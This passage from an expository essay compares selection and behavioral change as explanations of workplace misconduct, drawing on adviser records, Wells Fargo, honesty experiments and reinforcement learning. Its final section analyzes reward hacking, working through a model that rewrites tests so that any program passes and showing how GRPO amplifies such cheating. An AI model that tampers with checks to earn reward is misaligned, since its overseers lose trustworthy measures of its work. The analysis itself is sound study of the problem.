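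Advisers with clean records often change jobs because they have a better offer, so they may be a poor comparison group for offenders. Egan and colleagues therefore looked at firms that had closed or merged, where everyone had to find a new position. Offenders from these firms were 16 to 23 percentage points less likely than their colleagues to find work in the industry. Those who did find work tended to join firms with more misconduct.

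This is good evidence of sorting, because different kinds of people end up at different firms. It is weaker evidence that offenders seek out lenient employers, because some may have accepted the only offer they received. The firms may also have hired them for their clients rather than out of tolerance for misconduct, since *Misconduct and market implications* notes that much of the money an adviser manages follows them to a new firm. Egan and colleagues estimate that dismissing a recent offender saves a firm about $55,000 in expected settlements over the next year. Offenders who kept their jobs brought in about $52,000 more in annual revenue than those who lost them, so keeping a productive offender can be nearly as profitable as dismissing one.

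Moving offenders between firms does not by itself create more of them, but it could change behavior. An adviser who expects to find another job after being dismissed has less reason to obey the rules. Selection by lenient firms could therefore weaken the incentive to be honest throughout the industry, even for advisers who never move.

The 27 percent in the table who left the brokerage industry may include people who still sell financial products to the public. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2021), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, point out that many advisers can choose oversight by state insurance regulators instead of federal regulation. The state rules are often laxer, which gives advisers with a bad record a reason to switch.

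These findings don't explain why advisers commit a first offense. Almost one in five advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. But BrokerCheck has no measure of advisers' honesty before their careers began, so it cannot show whether a firm with many first offenders hired people who were already dishonest.

### New colleagues after a merger

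Colleagues are another possible cause of a first offense. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) report in *Is Fraud Contagious?* that many advisers from Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage with a reputation for fraud, moved to other firms after regulators expelled it. Their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds. The newcomers may have taught them how, but firms willing to hire from Stratton Oakmont may also have employed people who were already inclined to cheat.

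Mergers help to separate these explanations. Suppose a firm with branches in Tulsa and Omaha merges with a competitor that has branches in the same cities. One of the newcomers in Tulsa has a misconduct record, while none of those in Omaha do. The firm's original advisers did not choose these colleagues, and the executives who arranged the merger probably did not consider one person's record in Tulsa. If the original Tulsa advisers then start to commit more misconduct than those in Omaha, sorting is unlikely to be the reason.

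In the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*, Gerken explained that people often choose to associate with others like themselves, so similar conduct among colleagues is normally weak evidence that they influenced each other. A merger exposes some employees to known offenders without giving them that choice. It might also bring new managers, sales targets or pay, so Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in the published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?*, compared branches of the same firm in the same merger, since these changes would affect both. They found that advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it.

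In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, a summary for managers published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, Dimmock and Gerken report a 37 percent increase in the likelihood of misconduct. They calculate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases among colleagues. Honest colleagues rarely seem to make dishonest ones more honest.

The study provides much stronger evidence of behavioral change than the Stratton Oakmont story does, but some doubts remain. Clients in Tulsa might be unusually easy to mislead, which could explain both the newcomer's record and the original staff's later offenses. Advisers who dislike their new colleagues can also leave, although researchers can use BrokerCheck to follow them to their next firm.

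Selection can also cause behavioral change. Suppose a steep bonus attracts new salespeople who commit ten offenses. If the estimate from mergers applies, their colleagues will commit about six more as a result. A study comparing each colleague with their own past would correctly classify those six as behavioral change, even though none would have happened without the newcomers. Screening out such applicants could then prevent their colleagues' offenses as well as their own.

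### Advisers who lost money on their homes

Advisers' behavior may also change when they need money. In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct*, Dimmock, Gerken and van Alfen (2021) matched advisers' records with their home addresses and compared each adviser's misconduct over time with that of colleagues who lived in the same ZIP code. Advisers committed more misconduct when their home values fared worse, a pattern that selection cannot explain.

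The pattern also held for misconduct against customers in other states, whose homes were in different markets. This makes it less likely that the rise came only from local clients who were hurt by the same fall in house prices and complained about losses they would otherwise have ignored. An earlier abstract of *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* attributes part of the rise to deliberate acts such as churning, or trading excessively in a client's account to earn commissions. Worry or distraction is a less convincing explanation for churning than for careless mistakes.

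The increase was larger among advisers who had less to lose professionally from misconduct. This suggests that advisers weighed the gain against the risk to their careers, which looks more like a response to incentives than a habit. A commission that an adviser had been unwilling to cheat for may have become more tempting after a large loss, so the same incentive scheme can produce different amounts of misconduct as employees' circumstances change.

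### Who left Wells Fargo and who stayed

The adviser records show where offenders go, but they show less about honest people who leave because they do not want to cheat. The scandal over unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo offers more detail. The bank's independent directors hired a law firm that conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

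Bank leaders set sales goals that they expected only half of the regions to meet. Managers ranked branches and regions against one another, and some called their staff several times a day to ask about sales. The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, while one who averaged 13 could earn $800. But employees who missed their goals risked poor reviews, and some lost their jobs. The lawyers read 1,341 files on employees who were dismissed or resigned over sales misconduct. These employees often blamed the pressure to sell and seldom mentioned bonuses. The directors acknowledge that this may have been partly an excuse, but the threat of dismissal was as much a part of the incentive scheme as the bonus.

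The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016, or roughly 1 percent of the retail bank's staff each year. Nearly all of them were junior. Between 2011 and 2015, only nine people above branch manager lost their jobs or resigned after such investigations. The board dismissed five senior executives for cause only after the scandal became public.

Others lost their jobs for selling too little, though the directors could not establish how many. Some of them may have been honest employees who refused to invent sales. In a 2012 letter to executives, quoted in the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* (2020) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, an employee complained that staff who did not open fake accounts received written warnings, while those who did were rewarded unless they got caught.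 The letter describes the kind of attrition that would leave a bank with more cheats, but it is one employee's account.

Many more people left for reasons the bank did not connect to misconduct. Annual turnover was between 30 and 41 percent from 2011 to 2015, but high turnover is common in retail banking. In 2010, 33 percent of the bank's tellers left, compared with 28 percent at other financial companies. The bank later set up a program to rehire former employees, including people who had left because of sales pressure. Those who left because of the pressure were not necessarily more honest than those who stayed, and may have been worse at selling.

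The bank often favored people with high sales when it made promotions. The head of the Arizona region took it from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, and the bank sent other regional leaders to study her methods. Arizona was also one of the centers of simulated funding, in which employees moved customers' money into new accounts to make the accounts appear to be in use. The board dismissed the regional head in 2017. Promoted staff could also spread bad practices. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that products came as a package when they did not.

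Even with all these departures, the share of cheats may not have increased. Suppose a bank has 1,000 employees, half of whom can meet their goals honestly. Of the other 500, 250 cheat and 250 refuse. If the bank catches and dismisses 25 of the cheats, while 75 of those who refuse quit or lose their jobs, 900 people remain and 225 of them cheat. The share of cheats is still a quarter, although three times as many honest people as cheats have left. Attrition raises that share only if cheats leave at a lower rate than all other employees taken together.

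Of the employees who left Wells Fargo for any reason, at most one in 30 was dismissed over sales violations. The effect of attrition therefore depends mostly on how many of the others had cheated, which nobody knows.

The evidence that behavior changed is stronger. As goals became harder to reach, the share of new checking and savings accounts that customers funded with more than a token amount fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012. It rose again after the bank began to ease its goals and monitor sales more closely in 2013, and exceeded 95 percent by 2016. In 2002, nearly all the staff of one Colorado branch took part in a scheme to claim false credit during a sales campaign, some of them on their managers' instructions. The branch is unlikely to have hired almost only people who were already inclined to cheat.

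Turnover was so high that many of the employees who opened accounts in 2016 probably did not work at the bank in 2012. An investigator could use the bank's files to help distinguish selection from behavioral change by following each banker's unused accounts as goals rose and fell, but the directors' consultants instead reported trends by quarter, state and region.

### Detected and actual misconduct

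These records contain only misconduct that someone noticed and reported, so the recorded rate equals the actual rate multiplied by the chance of detection. The advisers' annual rate of 0.6 percent could mean that 2 percent offended and 30 percent of those were caught, or that 12 percent offended and only 5 percent were caught. BrokerCheck cannot reveal an offense that nobody reported, whereas the restaurant software searched old sales data for thefts that managers had missed.

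Executives at Wells Fargo confused the two rates. When the chief executive learned that the bank dismissed about 1 percent of its retail staff each year for sales violations, he concluded that the other 99 percent were doing their jobs properly. The directors pointed out that the 1 percent included only people the bank had caught. The figure also covered only one year, so the share who offended at some point was higher.

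Estimates of how many Wells Fargo employees took part in misconduct vary widely. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, sales goals and pressure from managers led thousands of employees to break the law or act unethically. The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal* quotes a statement of facts, which the bank accepted as true in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, that tens of thousands of employees faced allegations of unethical sales practices between 2011 and 2015. In its 2020 charges against former executives, the OCC alleged that hundreds of thousands of employees took part in misconduct over at least 14 years. These figures cover different periods and kinds of conduct, and an allegation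 is not proof. But even the lower estimates suggest that the 5,300 dismissals are a poor guide to how many people cheated.

Detection can also change over time. The number of employees leaving the bank after sales investigations peaked at 447 in the last quarter of 2013. Around then, the bank paused its active search for violations for several months, partly because executives worried about how many people it was firing. A fall in dismissals during such a pause would not show that employees had become more honest. The share of accounts that customers used depends less on detection, though simulated funding could inflate it. The directors' consultants removed suspected cases of simulated funding from the Los Angeles figures and found the same trends.

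Advisers' disciplinary records are hardest to interpret when one group's offenses are easier to detect than another's. Egan and colleagues found more misconduct at firms that serve ordinary households than at other firms, and more in counties with older and less educated residents. These customers may complain more readily, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the pattern was the same for offenses that customers reported and for those that firms or regulators discovered.

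Closer supervision after a first offense could make repeat offending look more common than it is. To explain the whole fivefold gap between past offenders and the average adviser, it would have to make detection five times as likely. That is impossible if the average adviser's offenses have more than a one in five chance of being detected, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance.

The evidence that offenders move to lenient firms depends less on detection, because it concerns how employers respond to offenses already on record. However, an adviser with undiscovered offenses can still join a firm with a clean reputation. A firm with few recorded offenses may therefore employ honest people or people who have not yet been caught.

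## Honesty tests of bankers, civil servants and students choosing careers

Disciplinary records omit unnoticed misconduct and begin only after a person enters the profession. Honesty tests avoid both problems by giving people a private opportunity to lie for money and using probability to estimate how often they lied. The tests don't depend on an employer, so students can take them before they start work.

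### Comparing reports with chance

In a typical test, a participant tosses a coin or rolls a die in private and earns money according to the result they report. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) describes an early version by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, in which Swiss students each rolled a die once. The two best-paid numbers made up 62 percent of the reports, compared with the third or so expected if every student had been honest. Many students had clearly lied, but the researchers could not tell which ones, because anyone who reported a good number might have rolled it.

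A group's cheating is easier to estimate, and the calculation is the same as for the online coin-toss game. The cheat rate, *c*, is the proportion of rounds in which people claim a win whatever the result. If a group reports winning 58 percent of its fair coin tosses, then 0.58 = 0.5 + 0.5*c*, which gives a cheat rate of 16 percent. The calculation assumes that nobody lies to their own disadvantage, and it cannot show whether a few people lied every time or many people lied occasionally.

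Repeating the test gives an estimate of how often each person cheats. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, had Danish students guess 40 rolls of a die in their heads, see each result and then say what they had guessed. A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheat rate of 40 percent. An honest student averages 6.7 correct guesses but will often get two or three more or fewer by luck, which moves the estimated cheat rate by about 7 percentage points. These errors mostly cancel out across hundreds of students, but not for one person.

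Light cheating is especially hard to detect. Hanna and Wang asked people to roll a die 42 times and paid them for each point they reported. Honest totals average 147, and only about one in a hundred honest people would reach 173. Someone who reported four ones as sixes would add 20 points and usually stay below 173.

### Reminding bankers of their jobs

After several banking scandals, the economist Michel Maréchal told Scientific American that the key question was whether banks made their employees dishonest or dishonest people chose to work in banks. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, studied this question with 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in the industry for an average of 11.5 years.

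The researchers randomly chose some employees to answer seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them. The others answered unrelated questions, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times and reported the results, with about $20 at stake on each toss. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid only those who reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

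Employees who had answered the unrelated questions reported winning 51.6 percent of their tosses, close to what honest people would report. Those reminded of their jobs reported 58.2 percent. A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in 30. Cohn and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the second group cheated. Similar reminders had no significant effect on 133 employees from other industries or on 222 students, who were asked about banking.

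Because the bankers were randomly assigned their questions, the result points to behavioral change, but it does not show that pay caused it. Cohn and colleagues blame the industry's informal norms. They argue that if the questions had worked by reminding people of bonuses, the effect should have been larger in units such as trading, where competitive pay is more common, and it was not. But splitting the sample by type of unit left only about 30 people in each group, so the study could easily have missed such a difference.

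The experiment also does not show how the bankers came to react this way. They may have learned to behave differently at work, or the bank may have hired people who already did. The students' lack of reaction does not rule out either explanation, since most of them were presumably not future bankers.

Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 employees of a commercial bank in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. The table shows their results beside the original ones. The original rates for non-bankers and students come from *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us* (Collins, 2022), which takes them from the study's supplementary material.

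| Participants | Wins reported without reminder | Wins reported with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers, original study | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Other employees, original study | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students, original study | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Bankers, Asia Pacific | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Bankers, Middle East | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Other employees, Asia Pacific | 54.8% | 58.5% |

In the two new banks combined, the reminder raised reported wins by 1.2 percentage points. The averages and their spread imply a plausible range from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 4. An effect as large as the original study's 6.6 points is therefore unlikely in these banks. But the original estimate was imprecise, with a range from almost zero to about 13 points. If the true effect were the same everywhere, results this far apart would still occur about one time in nine.

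Rahwan and colleagues also offered about $14 a toss instead of the original study's $20, and told participants that the survey concerned norms and attitudes among professionals, which may have made some of them more careful. It is unclear whether the reminder worked in the Middle East. Bankers in the original study were more likely to complete word puzzles with banking terms after answering questions about their jobs, but those in the Middle East were not. Most of the reminded Middle Eastern bankers turned the letters "_ _ock" into "clock" rather than "stock", perhaps because their bank did not trade shares.

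The researchers' main disagreement is about which banks took part. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to participate. Cohn and colleagues replied that publicity about their own study could have influenced both the banks' decisions and the participants' behavior. They added that commercial banks may differ in culture, and in the people they attract, from banks that also trade and manage investments. Rahwan and colleagues had themselves warned that banks with a sound culture were more likely to take part.

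Selection among banks could thus have hidden a real effect. Publicity about such research is a less convincing explanation. About 30 percent of the Asia Pacific bankers said they knew of it, but the reminder also made almost no difference among the others.

Collins argues that the reply gives no positive reason to believe the original result. Cohn and colleagues found a similar pattern among 80 employees of other banks, but it was not statistically significant. Collins also describes an experiment by Huber and colleagues in which finance professionals behaved more honestly in a financial setting. Together, these results make it doubtful that thinking about work generally leads bankers to cheat. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of working in a bank, because answering seven questions is very different from spending years among colleagues who may cheat.

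The original figures could suggest that banking attracts honest people, since bankers without the reminder reported fewer wins than the other employees and students. Collins offers this interpretation to show how easy it is to build a story from the data, and attributes both it and the original conclusion to chance. The comparison is also unreliable because nobody assigned people to professions at random. For example, 88 percent of the non-bankers were men, compared with about 60 percent of the bankers.

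### Students before they entered finance

*Trustworthiness in the Financial Industry* (Gill, Heinz and colleagues, 2020) tested sorting more directly. In 2013 the researchers measured the trustworthiness of 265 business and economics students at Goethe University Frankfurt, in Germany's financial center. More than six years later, they contacted the students again to find out where they worked.

The students played a trust game. The first player received 8 euros and could send any whole number of them to the second. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much, if any, to give back. Each student made decisions in both roles, including how much to return for every amount they might receive. The average share they returned measured their trustworthiness.

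Students who most wanted to work in finance returned 16.6 percent, compared with 24.4 percent among those least interested. The 75 students who later took their first permanent job in finance had returned 14.8 percent in 2013, while the 146 who started elsewhere had returned 22.7 percent. Those who entered finance were therefore less trustworthy, but they were not clearly less trusting, because the two groups had sent similar amounts as first players.

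Some students had already done internships at financial firms, which might have changed their behavior. When Gill and colleagues left these students out, the gap grew from about 8 percentage points to 12. It was about 7 points among students in their first three semesters, who had not yet taken specialized finance courses. Training and work experience are therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Employers did not seem to screen out the less trustworthy students. Among the 83 students who had expressed the strongest interest in finance, those who got jobs there had returned 11.7 percent and the others 20.8 percent. The study cannot show whether financial firms preferred less trustworthy applicants, perhaps for some related quality, or whether these students tried harder to get in. Across the whole group, students who entered finance had sent more than half of their job applications to financial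 firms, compared with 7.5 percent among the rest.

This is good evidence of sorting, but it does not show that finance attracts people who break rules. A student who keeps all the money disappoints the other player but does not lie or break any rule of the game. Gill and colleagues cite research linking behavior in trust games to loan repayment, but they did not measure their students' conduct at work. The published version, *Social Preferences of Young Professionals and the Financial Industry* (2023), reports that students eager to work in finance were also less willing to cooperate, which is also different from being dishonest.

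Money may have attracted the students who entered finance. They rated income and benefits as more important than the other students did, but the two groups valued most other job features similarly. High pay could therefore attract less trustworthy people even if the work gave them no special chance to cheat.

### Opposite results in India and Denmark

Studies of government jobs have measured cheating directly. Hanna and Wang gave the 42-roll test to 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. The students reported an average of 168 points, and 34 percent reported a total that only about one in a hundred honest people would reach. Students with above-median scores were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job than the rest. That difference is only weakly significant, but the relationship is statistically stronger when calculated from each student's exact score.

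The students could also divide 50 rupees between themselves and a charity. Those who kept more were more likely to prefer government work. India selects many officials by competitive examination, but choosing the most able applicants would probably not change how honest the workforce is, because ability had no clear relationship with cheating.

Barfort and colleagues found the opposite among 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. Students who ranked public administration among their two favorite kinds of job, out of eight, had an average cheat rate of 36 percent, compared with 46 percent for the others. An estimated 14 to 17 percent of all the students almost never cheated, while 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time.

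These results concern the jobs students wanted, which may differ from the jobs they got. By the end of 2017, 155 of the Danish students had graduated and started work. The gap in cheating between those in public service and those elsewhere was about as large as in the main study, but there were too few graduates to rule out chance.

### Pay and opportunities for corruption

One explanation is that government jobs in India offer more ways to make money dishonestly. In Hanna and Wang's model, a person applies for a government job if

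*k* + *g*(*P*, *C*) > *f*(*A*)

where *k* is the government salary and *f*(*A*) is what the person could earn in the private sector, which rises with ability, *A*. The term *g*(*P*, *C*) is the extra value of the government job to that person. It rises with *P*, their desire to serve the public, and with *C*, their willingness to profit from corruption. A job with many opportunities for bribes is therefore worth more to a dishonest person than to an honest one at the same salary. In Denmark, which regularly ranks among the least corrupt countries, the same job offers a dishonest person much less.

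Pay could produce the same pattern. New graduates in the Danish study's fields typically earn about 5,000 kroner ($830) a month less in government than in the private sector. Students who ranked pay among the most important features of a job cheated more and were less interested in public service. Dishonest students were especially interested in finance, the best-paid option. By contrast, many poorer countries with serious corruption pay officials more than they could earn in the private sector.

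Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between their favorite public and private jobs under nine different pay gaps. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, students who still chose the public job had an average cheat rate of 31 percent, compared with 43 percent among those who chose the private one. This difference in cheat rates narrowed as public pay rose. Once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more than the private one, the students who chose it had the higher cheat rate.

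These choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that raising officials' pay may make them less willing to risk their jobs for a bribe, while attracting more applicants who would take one. The effect on applicants looks modest in Denmark. Each extra 1,000 kroner of public pay narrowed the difference in cheat rates by about 0.4 percentage points, so closing the usual pay gap would narrow it by about 2 points.

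Pay does not seem to be the whole explanation. Adjusting for how much students valued pay and how much they gave to charity reduced the difference in cheat rates by 30 percent, and better measures of these motives might account for more. Barfort and colleagues could not test the role of corruption, because they did not vary how easily officials could get away with it. In the Bogotá experiment, which varied the chance to steal while keeping a job's pay fixed, honest students avoided the job when theft became possible.

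Both explanations are plausible, and comparing India with Denmark cannot separate them because the countries differ in pay, corruption and much else, including how governments hire. Researchers could run a better test by advertising the same government post in different places, varying the salary and the frequency of audits independently, and giving every applicant a dice test. If higher pay attracted more cheats even where audits were frequent, that would support the explanation based on pay. If frequent audits deterred cheats from applying at the same salary, opportunity would matter too.

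### Dice scores and nurses' absences

The dice results are relevant to rule-breaking at work only if people who lie about dice also break rules in their jobs. Hanna and Wang tested this with 165 government nurses in Karnataka, India. They could not pay government workers in cash, so the nurses played for sweets. For another study, inspectors had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centers over more than two years and recorded who was at work. Nurses with above-median dice scores were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent.

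A nurse's dice score was unrelated to the attendance of the doctor at the same center. This makes it less likely that the result reflected bad conditions at certain health centers, which might make everyone there both less honest and less willing to come to work. The nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery and success at work did not predict their absences. Hanna and Wang's published article (2017) concludes that cheating on the task is a meaningful predictor of corruption.

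The visits took place before the dice test, so "predictor" is a strong word for this evidence. Nurses who had often been absent tended to report high scores, but the study does not show that a score can forecast how a new nurse will behave. The relationship was also modest, and statistically weak when the calculation used exact scores. Absence is only one kind of misconduct, and a nurse who skips work may still refuse bribes.

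Other studies offer some support for such tests. Barfort and colleagues cite work by Cohn, Maréchal and Noll, and by Cohn and Maréchal, that links cheating in similar tasks to rule-breaking elsewhere. This link makes the tests useful for comparing large groups, but an employer would have trouble using them to screen applicants. Applicants who knew that a high dice total could count against them would have good reason to report a total close to 147.

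### Testing people before and after they join

The nurses had worked for the government for an average of 8.5 years when they took the test. Some may have been dishonest when they joined, while others may have become used to cheating in a job where absence often went unpunished. Nurses with longer government service had higher dice scores. The job may have changed them, but the same pattern would appear if honest nurses had left sooner, or if earlier recruits had been less honest from the start. A single test of people already in a job cannot separate these explanations.

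Testing people before they enter a profession can reveal sorting, as in Frankfurt, but researchers would have to test the same people again later to see how the work changes them. Suppose students who later join banks have an average cheat rate of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among their classmates. Five years later the rates are 30 and 12 percent. Someone who ran only the second test would find a gap of 18 percentage points and might blame the banks for all of it. The first test shows that 10 of those points were there at the start. The other 8 arose because the bankers' rate rose by 10 points while their classmates' rose by 2.

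Researchers would also need to retest people who had left banking. Otherwise bankers could appear to become less honest on average because the honest ones had quit. Gill and colleagues were well placed to run such a study, since they reached 86 percent of their students again in 2019 and 2020. But the interviews covered only the students' careers and did not repeat the trust game.

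## How reinforcement learning changes a policy, and whether that is selection

An AI model is much easier to test repeatedly than a banker, because developers can save copies throughout training and give each one the same tasks. The mathematics of training closely resembles that of selection, and some AI researchers argue that selection is the better description of a rise in cheating, even though the rise occurs within a single model and so might seem to be behavioral change by definition.

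### A single training step

Policy gradient methods make actions more probable when above-average reward follows them. At each step, a popular version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores several attempts at the same task and compares them (Rad, Filom and colleagues, *Rate or Fate?*, 2026).

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It makes eight attempts, which differ because its output is partly random. In seven, it leaves the tests unchanged and writes a program that passes half of them, scoring 0.5. In the eighth, it rewrites the tests so that any program would pass, and scores 1.0.

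The average score is 0.5625. The tampering attempt is 0.4375 above the average, and each honest attempt is 0.0625 below it. This difference is an attempt's advantage. GRPO also divides it by the standard deviation of the eight scores, a measure of their spread, which gives 2.65 for the tampering attempt and −0.38 for each honest one. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers, or weights, by

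Δθ = η × (1/*G*) × Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the step size, *G* for the number of attempts and *A*ᵢ for the advantage of attempt *i*. The policy π gives the probability of attempt *y*ᵢ on task *x*, and ∇ log π is the direction in which changing the weights raises that probability fastest. A positive advantage moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. In this example, the step makes tampering more probable. It makes the seven honest attempts less probable only because another attempt scored higher.

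Subtracting the average makes the update less erratic and hardly changes its direction over many samples. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size between scores. If tampering had scored 0.51 instead of 1.0, its normalized advantage would still be 2.65. Economists would call this scheme high-powered, because a tiny difference in measured results can produce as large an update as a big one.

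Normalization also gives rare successes more weight. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculates that when a proportion *p* of attempts succeed, each success has a normalized advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This advantage is 2.65 when one attempt in eight succeeds and almost 10 when one in 100 does. If every attempt gets the same score, all the advantages are zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the rewards then have no effect on the model.

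### The replicator equation

The update changes a very large number of weights, but its effect is easier to follow if we track only how often the model behaves in each way. Suppose a training step multiplies each behavior's share *p* by *e*^(η*r*), where *r* is the behavior's average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

When the step size is small, *e*^(η*r*) is close to 1 + η*r*. Rescaling divides each share by about 1 + η*r̄*, where *r̄* is the average reward across all the model's attempts. The new share is therefore about *p* × [1 + η(*r* − *r̄*)], so the share has changed by η*p*(*r* − *r̄*). Treating training as continuous and measuring time in units that absorb the step size gives

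d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe types that reproduce at different rates. A behavior's share grows in proportion to both its current size and the behavior's advantage over the average. In terms of the Price equation, the whole change is selection, because the behaviors stay the same and only their shares change.

Suppose a model cheats on 1 percent of its attempts. Cheating always earns 1.0 and honest work always earns 0.5. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the cheating share by *e* and the honest share by *e*^0.5 before rescaling, so the ratio of cheating to honest work grows by a factor of *e*^0.5, or about 1.65. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches 148 to 99 after 10 steps, so the model then cheats 60 percent of the time. After 20 steps it cheats more than 99 percent of the time.

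Honest work earns 0.5 throughout, but cheating raises the average from 0.505 to 0.8 over the first 10 steps. An honest attempt is therefore close to average at the start and well below it by step 10. The honest salespeople who kept missing the bonus were in a similar position.

### A slow start

In the simplest version of a language model, each behavior has a number called a logit, rather than a stored share that is multiplied directly. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the total. Adding a behavior's reward *r* to its logit would multiply its share by *e*^*r*, as in the example.

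Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by *p*(*r* − *r̄*), which has one more factor of *p* than the replicator equation has. A behavior that makes up 1 percent of attempts contributes to only 1 percent of the updates, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Hennes and colleagues removed the extra factor so that training would follow the replicator equation more closely. In card games where the rewards changed partway through training, their method adapted faster than the ordinary gradient.

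In the cheating example, the extra factor makes learning about 50 times slower at first. The first step raises the logarithm of the ratio of cheating to honest work by 0.01, compared with 0.5 under the multiplication rule. The table shows how often the model would cheat under each rule with a step size of 1. The last column uses the ordinary gradient but divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does.

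| Steps | Multiply by exp(reward) | Ordinary softmax gradient | Softmax gradient, normalized rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.1% | 35% |
| 20 | over 99% | 1.2% | 99% |
| 50 | over 99% | 1.9% | over 99% |
| 100 | over 99% | 14% | over 99% |
| 120 | over 99% | 87% | over 99% |

With the ordinary gradient, the model cheats less than 2 percent of the time after 50 steps, so a developer who checked it then might conclude that there was little to worry about. Most of the rise in cheating comes between steps 100 and 120. A larger step size would make the rise come sooner, but it would still be sudden and follow a long period in which cheating was rare.

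Normalization removes most of the delay in this example because nearly every attempt scores exactly 0.5. The standard deviation is therefore only 0.05 at first, and dividing by it makes the update 20 times larger. Real scores usually vary more. If half the honest programs scored 1 and half scored 0, honest work would still earn 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation would be about 0.5 and normalization would only double the speed. The last column also assumes very large groups of attempts. When a model cheats 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight contain no cheating to reinforce.

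Even a small gap in reward can decide the outcome if training continues long enough. Rad and colleagues analyze a scorer that makes mistakes, using the proportion of correct solutions it accepts minus the proportion of wrong ones it accepts. In their model, wrong solutions eventually take over if this difference is negative, and correct ones do if it is positive. The size of the difference affects only how long this takes. For example, if the scorer accepts half of the correct programs and every program that tampers with the tests, the difference is −0.5, so the wrong solutions eventually take over.

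Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small language model to write Python programs while deliberately adding errors to the scores used as its rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative. The experiment supports the mathematics, but it does not show that models discover ways to cheat, because the researchers introduced the errors themselves.

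### Behaviors the model never tries

In all these equations, a share of zero stays at zero. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small one can have the same effect. If a model would tamper with the tests once in a million attempts and training includes 8,000 attempts, the chance that tampering occurs during training is less than 1 percent. The model can then finish training without cheating, however much reward cheating would have earned.

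Unlike a response to an incentive, reinforcement can strengthen only behavior that has already occurred. A salesperson who hears about a new bonus can work out that inventing a sale would pay, even if nobody in the office has ever done it. A language model can also reason its way to a new form of cheating during an attempt, but training can reward that reasoning only if it occurs.

Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen reasoning the model already uses, but cannot reliably extend its abilities to tasks it never solves. That would follow if the model had a fixed list of behaviors, but attempts consist of many smaller steps, and training can make each step more common until a once extremely unlikely combination begins to appear. Different behaviors also depend on many of the same weights. Rewarding a small edit to the tests might therefore make a larger one more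 likely, even if the larger one has never occurred and so has never been directly reinforced.

### What corresponds to a person

If a salesperson corresponds to the whole network, training is behavioral change, and its closest human parallel is a reinforced habit. The update formula uses the attempts and their scores but not what the model expected to gain, so it works the same way whether the model rewrote the tests to get a higher score or by accident.

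The answer changes if a salesperson corresponds to one component policy of a model that has several. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

π(*y* | *x*) = *w*₁π₁(*y* | *x*) + *w*₂π₂(*y* | *x*) + …

Each πᵢ is a component policy, and each *w*ᵢ is the probability that the model uses it. In the mathematical model, the components are fixed and training can change only the weights *w*, which are unrelated to the internal weights θ. Components that earn less reward than the best one gradually disappear, which is selection.

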